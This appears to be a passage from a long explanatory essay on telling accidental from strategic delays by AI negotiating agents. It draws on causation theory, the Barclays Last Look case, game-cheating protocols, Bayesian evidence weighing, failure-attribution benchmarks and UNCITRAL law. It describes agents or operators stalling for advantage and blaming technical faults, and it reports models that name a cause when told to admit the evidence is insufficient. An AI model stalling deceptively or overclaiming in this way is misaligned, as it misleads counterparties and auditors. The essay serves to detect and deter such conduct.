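The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known way of handling such cases. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Let E be 1 if the error occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it has its usual length. In the changed case, the turn takes:

T = 38 + 96E + 100A seconds

The reply is late if T is more than 120. The equation also gives what the result would have been if someone had changed E or A, and a causal claim depends on that.

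The definition has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. All three count any single event that passes the but-for test as a cause, but they differ in what an investigator may suppose about the other events. The two earlier versions let the investigator suppose that the answer had its usual length. The error then makes the difference between 38 and 134 seconds, so it is a cause. By the same reasoning, the long answer is also a cause. Further conditions rule out false causes that this freedom would otherwise allow.

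The 2015 version, which is Halpern's alone, is simpler. A candidate, which can be one event or a combination, is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the candidate would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while some other variables stay at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

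The answer was in fact long, so the investigator can no longer suppose a short one when testing the error. The error and the long answer each fail the second condition on their own, but they pass together because changing both brings the turn down to 38 seconds. The combination is therefore the cause, and each delay is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition.

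Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a measure of how much each cause matters. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) explains it with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a cause decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide. In the running case, each delay has a responsibility of 1. In the changed case it is 1/2, because the other delay has to be removed before this one becomes decisive. The measure counts changes, not seconds, so a delay of 1,000 seconds would get the same 1/2 as one of 96.

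### What the timeline adds

The two delays came one after the other, and their order matters. In the changed case, the inventory lookup runs from 16:58:20 to 17:00:00, when the offer expires. The model hasn't begun its second answer by then, so that answer can't have caused the agent to miss the deadline, though it does make the reply even later.

Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model that records only who threw doesn't distinguish their throws. If the model also has two variables for whether each rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't under all three definitions. A trace can supply the equivalent variables by showing whether the agent was waiting for the tool or writing its answer when the offer expired. With that information,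 the rate-limit error is the cause, and the long answer isn't part of one. The delays would have the same causal status only if they overlapped, for example if the agent had started two lookups together at 16:58:20 and each had taken 110 seconds.

The verdict also changes if one delay caused the other. Suppose the model wrote a long answer because it was trying to work around the tool's error message. Without the error, the answer would have been its usual length and the turn would have taken 38 seconds. The error then passes the but-for test even in the changed case. An investigator could test for this link by re-running the prompt without the error message.

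In this approach, an event is a cause only relative to a model of what happened. Halpern considers that an advantage, because people who disagree about causes can then argue about which model describes the world better. When they disagree about a late reply, they can at least support their models with evidence.

### What critics object to

The definitions give stranger results when one delay is enough on its own and the other isn't. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, the 2015 definition counts only the first company as a cause. Under the earlier definitions, the second company also counts as a cause, but only if the first could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern says the right answer isn't clear, and notes that the law would typically treat the second company as a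 contributing cause.

The same thing can happen in a negotiation. If a tool error adds 40 seconds to a reply and a long answer adds 100, for a total of 178, the reply would take 138 seconds without the error and 78 without the long answer. Under the 2015 definition, the long answer is the only cause, because only removing it brings the reply within the 120-second limit. Yet an error that adds a single second is a full cause if it pushes a reply from 120 seconds to 121.

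Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to this with a poisoning example. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Jane's act is not part of the cause if Julie could have given him nothing, but it is if Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's part in the death should depend on Julie's other options.

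The tool's error has the same problem. If the model could have written its usual short answer, the 40-second error is not a cause of the lateness. Suppose instead that the agent had to attach a standard contract text, and even its shortest answer would have added 50 seconds. With the error, the turn would have taken at least 128 seconds, so shortening the answer alone would not have saved the deal. The error is now part of the cause, although the tool behaved the same way in both cases.

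Dyrkolbotn suggests treating anything that contributed to the outcome as a cause, and presuming that a possible cause did contribute unless independent evidence shows that something else blocked it. On that view, the 40-second error counts as a cause. In the changed case, the trace would be independent evidence that the long answer was not a cause, because it shows that the deadline had already passed.

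Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but argues that testing definitions against examples can't produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. Beckers starts instead from an idea also used in legal theory, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By this standard, both delays are causes in the changed case, since either one added to an ordinary turn is enough to produce the outcome. Beckers derives twelve precise definitions from this idea. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, but Beckers recommends a different one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that philosophers still lack a universal definition and that some now accept several.

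The simplest cases are less disputed. When two events are each enough to produce the outcome and neither comes first, the intuitive verdict is that both are causes, according to Beckers (2026) in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*.

If their agreement excuses lateness due to technical failure, the buyer and seller can specify, without waiting for a definition, whether the excuse applies only when the reply would otherwise have been on time. With that restriction, the error excuses the buyer in the running case (93 seconds) but not in the changed case (138 seconds). If the agreement excuses lateness whenever a failure contributed to it, the buyer is excused in both cases.

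### Decisions behind a genuine failure

The causal model so far begins with the rate-limit error, so nothing earlier can show up as a cause. Halpern makes this point about lung cancer: in a model with no variable for smoking, smoking can't be a cause. An operator that begins its account with the error leaves out its own decisions in the same way. Several of them could have changed the outcome in the running case:

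| Earlier decision | Alternative | Length of the turn | Where the decision may be on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small quota | One credit every 15 seconds instead of 30 | At most 114 s | The tool owner's account records |
| A slow model | One that writes 120 tokens a second instead of 80 | 104 s | The history of the operator's settings |
| No fallback | Using that morning's stock figures after the error | 95 s | The agent's code |
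| Spending the quota beforehand | Keeping one credit free for the negotiation | 93 s | The account's other lookups |

The calculations assume that the rest of the turn stays the same and that the software retries as soon as the tool allows. Each alternative would have met the deadline, so each of these decisions passes the but-for test. The seller's decision to let its offer expire after 120 seconds instead of 130 also passes. Almost any failure has many such causes, because someone could always have bought more capacity or allowed more time.

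To narrow the list, an investigator can ask what the operator knew. Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect. The doctor may be fully responsible in the causal sense, but not to blame if he couldn't have known about the side effect. Halpern and Chockler define the degree of blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew or, in legal arguments, what they should have known. If the quota had run out on one afternoon in ten and made a reply late each time, an operator that kept the same quota would have a degree of blame of 1/10 for a late reply on any given afternoon. If the quota had never run out before, the operator would have had much less reason to expect a late reply.

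An operator that knew about the risk may have accepted it because a small quota is cheaper or because a slower model may give better answers. For the delay to be strategic, the operator must have wanted the lateness or the chance of it. The date of the decision is useful evidence. If the operator set the quota six months before the negotiation, it can't have been aimed at this particular offer, though it could have been part of a general policy of answering slowly. It would be more suspicious if someone cut the quota at 16:50 that afternoon, or started a bulk job that used it up just before the offer was due. It would also matter whether the operator kept a larger quota for negotiations in which it wanted a quick deal.

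An operator usually sets the quota and retry rule and chooses the model before the turn starts. During the turn, the model chooses which tools to call and how much to write. Suppose the model used up the quota by requesting ten lookups while it considered the seller's previous offer. The delay at the tool is then both model-caused and an infrastructure delay. The operator also contributed if it could have capped the number of lookups and didn't.

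The prompt would show whether the model had been told about the quota. If it hadn't, the model probably didn't make the ten lookups to cause a delay. If the operator's instructions required ten lookups for every offer, the decision was the operator's. If another team in the company had used up the quota, the model and the people running the negotiation may not have known.

### Barclays and the "Last Look" hold

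Currency trading provides a well-documented case in which a company held back its replies and blamed technology. When a bank quotes prices electronically, a customer whose system detects a price change a few milliseconds before the bank's can trade at the bank's outdated price. Traders call this latency arbitrage. Barclays protected itself with a system called Last Look. According to the law firm Steptoe's *NYDFS Cracks Down on Last Look*, the system held each order for a set time and rejected it if the market price moved beyond a threshold during the hold.

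In November 2015, the New York State Department of Financial Services announced that Barclays would pay a $150 million penalty over the system. According to the regulator's consent order, quoted by Courthouse News, many of the trades Barclays rejected from 2009 to 2014 were not latency arbitrage or anything similar. Barclays had not tried to separate latency arbitrage and similar trades from those in which the price happened to move in the customer's favor after the customer's order arrived, according to the consent order's text in CFO. In effect, the bank used the hold to see whether it would lose money on a trade, and rejected the trade if the expected loss was large enough.

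Customers who asked about rejected orders heard about technical issues or got vague answers, as Finextra's *Barclays fined $150m for electronic FX trading misconduct* reports. The fullest account of how this came about is Euromoney's *Barclays’ FX fine*, which quotes internal messages from the order:

- In October 2008, an employee in client services in New York wrote that Last Look would let traders "profit check" orders. The employee told colleagues to say that a trade "was rejected because of latency" and not to talk about profit and loss.
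- In 2011, the managing director who headed automated electronic currency trading told staff not to involve the sales team or mention the system. If anyone asked, they should "obfuscate and stonewall".
- Later that year, the same person wrote that if rejections had surged, staff should "just blame it on the weekend IT release" and say that a fix was on the way.

Courthouse News also reports that, two years after the instruction to stonewall, a support employee said customers should be told that the support desk could neither confirm nor deny that Last Look existed.

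A perfect timing log would not have settled this case. It would have shown the same order, short hold and rejection if Barclays had only been protecting itself from latency arbitrage. The messages showed that staff knew the hold had another use and had prepared a technical excuse for it.

The rule itself was also evidence, because it rejected trades when the price moved against Barclays but not when it moved equally far against the customer. There is no reason an ordinary computer fault would favor one side. But a customer would have needed many rejected and accepted orders, along with the market prices during each hold, to find this pattern from outside.

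According to Steptoe, the regulator objected to Barclays' use of the Last Look hold as a general filter for unprofitable trades and to the lack of disclosure, not merely to its having a Last Look system. After the investigation began, Barclays changed the rule in late 2014 so that it also rejected trades that had become sufficiently unprofitable for the customer. But the bank neglected to update one platform, Euromoney reports, so 7% of its trading volume stayed under the old rule until August 2015. The regulator ordered Barclays to dismiss its global head of automated trading in electronic fixed income, currencies and commodities. Finance Magnates' *Barclays Forks Over Another $50m For FX Damages in Rigging Settlement* describes a later $50 million settlement with investors over the same practice, which still needed a judge's approval at the time.

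For the buyer's agent, the equivalent evidence would be the operator's instructions, the history of its settings, and any staff messages about what to tell sellers. A rule that delayed replies only when waiting favored the buyer would resemble the one at Barclays. The New York regulator could investigate the bank's internal messages, but an ordinary seller would need a court order or a contract giving it access to such records.

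### Players who blame the network

Designers of online games have the same problem. *Cheat-Proof Playout for Centralized and Distributed Online Games* (Baughman and Levine, 2001) describes how a player can benefit from a bad connection, real or pretended. When a player's update is missing, many games estimate the player's position from the last known position and speed, and they remove the player only after several updates in a row fail to arrive. A cheat can therefore withhold all but the last of these updates, watch what the others do, and then send a plausible position that gives the cheat an advantage, such as right behind an opponent. The cheat "simply claims to be on a congested, lossy link". Baughman and Levine conclude that the other players can't distinguish this from fair play.

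If the game instead waits for everyone's move, a player can hold back until the others have moved and then respond to what they did. A player who seems slow may be doing exactly that. Baughman and Levine's answer, the lockstep protocol, removes the benefit of waiting:

1. Each player chooses a move and sends only its hash, with random padding so that nobody can guess the move from the hash.
2. Once all the hashes have arrived, the players reveal their moves.
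3. Everyone checks each move against its hash.

A slow player sees only hashes before committing to a move, so it no longer matters whether the connection was really bad. The buyer and seller could adapt this by each committing to a price and agreeing to trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If the buyer commits to 63 and the seller to 57, they trade at 60. The hash hides each price until both sides have committed, so the buyer can't wait to see the seller's 57 and then match it to pay less.

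This wouldn't work for the seller's original offer, because the buyer already knows the price. It also wouldn't stop a buyer from delaying its commitment while it waits for another supplier's quote. After both sides have committed, the one that reveals last can still look at the other's price and go silent if it dislikes the result. Baughman and Levine assume that the game removes players who don't commit or reveal their moves in time. In a negotiation, the parties could require a deposit that the silent side forfeits.

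Lockstep also makes everyone wait for the slowest player. Baughman and Levine reduced the waiting with a second protocol, which makes players wait for each other only when their characters are close enough to interact. But *Low Latency and Cheat-proof Event Ordering for Peer-to-Peer Games*, by GauthierDickey, Zappala and colleagues (2004), points out that nearby characters can belong to players on different continents. The researchers calculate that one player in Mongolia would slow a group in the United States to one round every 1,092 milliseconds. That is far too slow for an action game, but the delay would be negligible for an offer that lasts two minutes. They also note that a player can still stall a lockstep game by sending nothing until the others remove that player.

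The NEO protocol gives each round a fixed length. Players send their moves encrypted and release the keys in the next round, and a move is void unless a majority of players received it in time. Two negotiators can't form a useful majority, so they would have to use an independent relay's clock to judge whether a move was on time.

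## How should the whole record be weighed in a dispute?

Suppose the seller asks an arbitrator to decide whether the buyer delayed on purpose. The arbitrator might have a signed error from the inventory tool, the operator's trace and the history of its settings. Each could fit either an accidental or a deliberate delay, so the arbitrator has to judge how much each should change the answer.

### What an independent signature is worth

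A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. For a late reply, it changes the odds like this:

odds of strategy after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if strategic) / P(evidence if innocent)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for negotiating agents, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of late replies are strategic, which gives odds of 5 to 95. A tool-signed rate-limit error accompanies 90% of innocent late replies and 20% of strategic ones. Strategic replies can come with real errors because an operator can cause them, for example by choosing a small quota. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, so the odds fall to 5/95 × 0.22 = 0.0117. The probability that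 the reply was strategic therefore falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

Now suppose the operator could have written the entry itself. An operator that stalls would often add one, so let it accompany 80% of strategic late replies. The ratio rises to 0.89, and the probability of strategy falls only to 4.5%. For 1,000 late replies, the numbers are:

| Evidence | Strategic replies | Innocent replies | Share that are strategic |
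|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Error with the tool's signature | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Error the operator could have written | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| No error, although the tool signs its errors | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| No error in the operator's own log | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |

The independent signature accounts for the difference between 1.2% and 4.5%. A missing signature can matter even more, but only if the tool normally signs errors, and few tools do so today.

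The result also depends on the starting estimate. If half of all late replies were strategic, the probability that this one was strategic would be 18% with the tool's signature and 47% without it. Measured error rates give some idea of how often innocent replies run into a failure, but there is almost no data on operators that stall. An arbitrator could therefore report the likelihood ratio and show what it implies for several starting estimates.

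The arbitrator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. For example, the tool's signed error and a notice on its status page may describe the same outage. Counting that outage twice would lower the probability to 0.3%, even though the arbitrator had learned almost nothing new.

The history of the operator's settings is separate evidence. Suppose someone cut the quota ten minutes before the offer arrived. Suppose also that, among late replies with a signed error, such a cut precedes 20% of the strategic ones and 1% of the innocent ones. The cut is then 20 times as common before a strategic late reply as before an innocent one, so it raises the probability of strategy from 1.2% to 19%. An arbitrator who requires strategy to be more likely than not would still reject the seller's claim.

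### Do the delays come when they pay?

A longer negotiation can show whether slow replies coincide with an advantage. Suppose the buyer's agent takes 40 turns, and delay would help the buyer in 10 of them. Eight of the agent's replies are slow, and 7 of those fall in the 10 turns where delay would help. If slowness were unrelated to advantage, an average of 2 slow replies would fall in those turns.

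Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance that at least 7 of the 8 slow replies fall in those turns is:

P = [C(10, 7) × C(30, 1) + C(10, 8)] / C(40, 8) = 3,645 / 76,904,685

If slow replies were scattered at random, the chance of this pattern would be about one in 21,000. That is different from the chance that the operator is innocent. An innocent operator's slow replies may not be random. If many offers expire at 17:00, many agents may query the inventory tool just before then, in the same turns where a delay could benefit the operator. Fifteen minutes of overload could slow all seven replies, making them closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. The choices in those turns may also be harder, so the model writes more and takes longer to reply.

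The result also depends on who decides which turns make delay advantageous, and at what point they decide. Suppose only 3 of the slow replies clearly belong to such turns. That count is unremarkable, since 3 or more would fall there by chance 31% of the time. But a seller who already knows which replies were slow could find reasons to move four more slow replies into the group and four fast ones out. To prevent this, the parties could agree on a rule in advance, such as counting every turn that starts with less than a minute left. Otherwise, someone who hasn't seen the timings should classify the turns.

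Searching many operators for suspicious patterns can also produce false positives. If a marketplace ran this test on 5,000 operators whose slow replies were all random, it would have a 21% chance of finding at least one pattern this strong. It would need to repeat the test on new turns before accusing anyone.

### Control traffic

To separate high load from strategy, an auditor can send control traffic, meaning similar requests for which nobody gains from a delay. In the running case, the auditor could send the same inventory query from two accounts during the negotiation:

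| Query from the auditor's account | Query from the operator's account, for another task | Likely source of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | The inventory tool is busy |
| Fast | Slow | The operator's quota or software |
| Fast | Fast | Something specific to the negotiation |

The third result would not prove that the delay was strategic, because a long contract could also slow only the negotiation. The queries can also affect what they measure, because an extra query from the operator's account could cause the next rate-limit error. The auditor could use the operator's ordinary lookups instead, if there are enough of them.

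The seller can run a different test without the operator's help. Before each offer, it could flip a coin to decide whether to warn that the price will rise if the offer lapses. The warning makes delay less attractive. Because the coin decides which offers carry the warning, busy periods should affect both groups about equally, and each offer's group is fixed before any reply arrives. If replies are consistently slower without the warning, chance and load are poor explanations for the difference.

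Even then, the choice may be easier when the price is about to rise, so the model writes a shorter answer. The auditor could check this by comparing token counts and re-running the prompts. If the extra time comes from a pause after the model has finished, easier choices can't explain it. The operator also mustn't know which offers belong to the test, or it could answer those promptly.

### How well software finds root causes

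Reading agents' logs by hand is slow. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people took 62.5 hours to examine 170 failed runs. Only about 8 of the runs failed mainly because of a system fault, such as a service the agent couldn't reach. Most research on automated diagnosis likewise concerns agents that do the wrong thing rather than agents that reply late.

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) reports one of the highest scores for finding the cause of an error. Its tool ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. The tool turns a log into a graph that links actions by their order within each agent, by messages between agents, and by data that one action produces and another uses. It then works backward from the error and ranks the earlier actions, mostly by their position in the log.

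However, all 550 test logs were synthetic, with one inserted bug each, and the bug types did not include slow services or failed requests. Position alone identified 87.3% of the causes. Wang had placed 60% of the bugs in the second or third step, which probably made position more useful than it would be in a real dispute. The tool also depends on the log being accurate, so it can't help a seller who suspects the operator of falsifying it.

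Other tests use more realistic failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on Who&When, a collection of failures with human labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 runs that failed without any inserted error. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into working systems, while *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) generates synthetic logs.

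| Source | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | 550 synthetic logs with inserted bugs | Right step in 94.9% |
| Zhu and Pu | 216 synthetic logs with inserted faults | Right step in 33.8–97.2%, depending on the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 250 runs of working systems with injected faults | Right fault type and location in at most 22% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short runs | Right step in 43–52% with five commercial models |
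| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long runs | Right step in 25–39% with the same models |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 natural failures | Right step in 30.3%, or 33.3% when the tool could re-run the system |

The tests differ in their tasks and models, but one comparison uses the same five models on both synthetic and natural failures. They scored 33.8–97.2% on Zhu and Pu's synthetic logs but only 9.6–24.3% on the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. A high score on synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to how a tool would perform in a dispute. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a much larger collection of 12,326 runs that also relies on injected errors.

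The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the closest to the running case. They used five applications whose agents communicate through A2A, and their ten fault types included timeouts and 15-second delays. The best model named the right fault type in 24.8% of the faulty runs. But when the researchers compared each slow tool call with a normal run on the same input, the median difference was exactly the 15 seconds they had injected. For a slow inventory tool, comparing durations with those of ordinary turns is probably more reliable than asking a language model to read the trace. Delays between agents were harder to measure because the span also included the receiving agent's work. Those spans ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in a normal run.

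The log's omissions also matter. When Zhu and Pu reduced their logs to fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry, the models still detected almost every failure but found the right origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When they removed only the content of the agents' decisions, no model found the right origin in any case. The inserted faults were wrong references to records, so the result doesn't apply directly to a delay, whose duration would remain visible. But it suggests that an investigator would have trouble explaining a long answer without its prompt and text.

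A tool may also name a cause when the evidence can't identify one. Zhu and Pu created pairs of failures with different origins but identical visible records, and told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. On the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4%, GPT-5.5 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max 100%. Asking the models to first rule out other explanations reduced the rates for the first three to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but made no difference for the other two.

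A deliberate hold and slow sending software may leave identical spans in a trace. Before relying on a tool to identify the cause of a delay, an arbitrator could test it on a few such pairs and check whether it reports that it can't tell them apart.

Other software has narrower uses, such as identifying which policy led an agent to call a tool. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that found the right source 64.5% of the time in a test with simulated tasks, compared with 60.4% for the best leading model on its own. This could help an arbitrator find the instruction behind a request to wait, but the method traces only the visible record, not what happened inside the model.

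### What the UNCITRAL model law covers

If nobody can establish the cause, the result may depend on who has to prove it. The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt, together with a guide. Neither contains a rule on late or missing replies, but three articles are relevant:

- **Article 7** attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The buyer's late acceptance would normally count as the buyer's own, but other law decides whether it still has any effect.
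- **Article 8**, which is optional, can stop one party from relying on an action that the other party couldn't reasonably have expected. It is about unexpected outputs, such as an unintended order, so it doesn't fit silence well.
- **Article 10** prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system. According to the guide, this includes failure to perform a contract. If a contract required a reply by 17:00, the use of an agent would not in itself excuse the buyer, but the article doesn't create a duty to reply.

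The drafters also considered a rule on a person's state of mind, and one suggestion was to infer it from how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. For the buyer's agent, that would mean looking at its prompt, quota and retry rules. The drafters left the matter to judges. Article 8 doesn't assign the burden of proof. The guide mentions operation logs as an example of useful disclosure, but the model law doesn't require anyone to disclose them.

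Companies can fill some of these gaps by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted with UNCITRAL, offers terms for this purpose. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved. It doesn't cover late replies either, but under one option, a party loses the right to disown an unexpected action unless it gives prompt notice. The buyer and seller could adopt a similar rule for technical excuses. If the buyer had to report a technical failure within a minute of the deadline, it would have less time to watch the market before deciding whether to claim one.

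### Rules that apply whatever the cause

The parties can also agree on what happens after a late reply without asking why it was late.

An automatic extension is the simplest such rule. With 30 extra seconds, the agent's reply at 17:00:09 would have been on time, and there would have been no dispute. But the buyer can use the extra time to look for a better price. Suppose the seller asks 60 per unit, and there is a 10% chance that another supplier will offer 57 within those 30 seconds. The extension is then worth 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 per unit to the buyer. A fee of 0.30 per unit would remove the average gain from waiting, but an honest buyer with a slow server would have to pay it too.

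A default outcome instead sets what happens if no reply arrives. In the running case, the offer lapses, which can give the buyer a reason to wait. The seller could remove that reason by committing not to offer the buyer a lower price until the next day. This works whether or not anyone can prove a delay was strategic. But it may block a deal that both sides want after a genuine technical failure, and the seller may be tempted to break its commitment. Treating silence as acceptance would remove the buyer's gain from waiting more directly, but it could bind a buyer whose agent had crashed, and it would give the seller a reason to interfere with the buyer's reply.

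Under a third rule, the party that controls the failed part bears the loss. If a relay shows that the reply left the buyer's side late, the buyer pays, even if the inventory tool or model provider was at fault. The buyer chose those suppliers and can switch, buy more capacity or seek compensation from them. The arbitrator only has to determine which side the delay arose on. The rule resembles the principle in UNCITRAL's guide that a business using an automated system bears the risk of the system's output.

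The rule also deters stalling with a smaller penalty. Suppose a delay gains the buyer 300, and the seller can prove that a delay was deliberate in one case out of ten. If the penalty requires such proof, it has to exceed 3,000 to make stalling unprofitable on average. If it applies to every late reply, a little over 300 is enough. An honest operator that is late in 1% of its turns would then pay an average of about 3 per turn, which it could treat as a cost of doing business.

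Even that may be unfair to a small operator, which can't prevent an outage at a large model provider and may have no affordable alternative. The rule could also give a seller who collects 300 for every late reply a reason to put complicated clauses in offers with short deadlines. In the running case, an unusual delivery clause in the seller's offer may have prompted the 4,800-token answer. The parties could limit this incentive by setting a minimum response time that increases with the length of the offer, though a short clause can also take a long time to work through.
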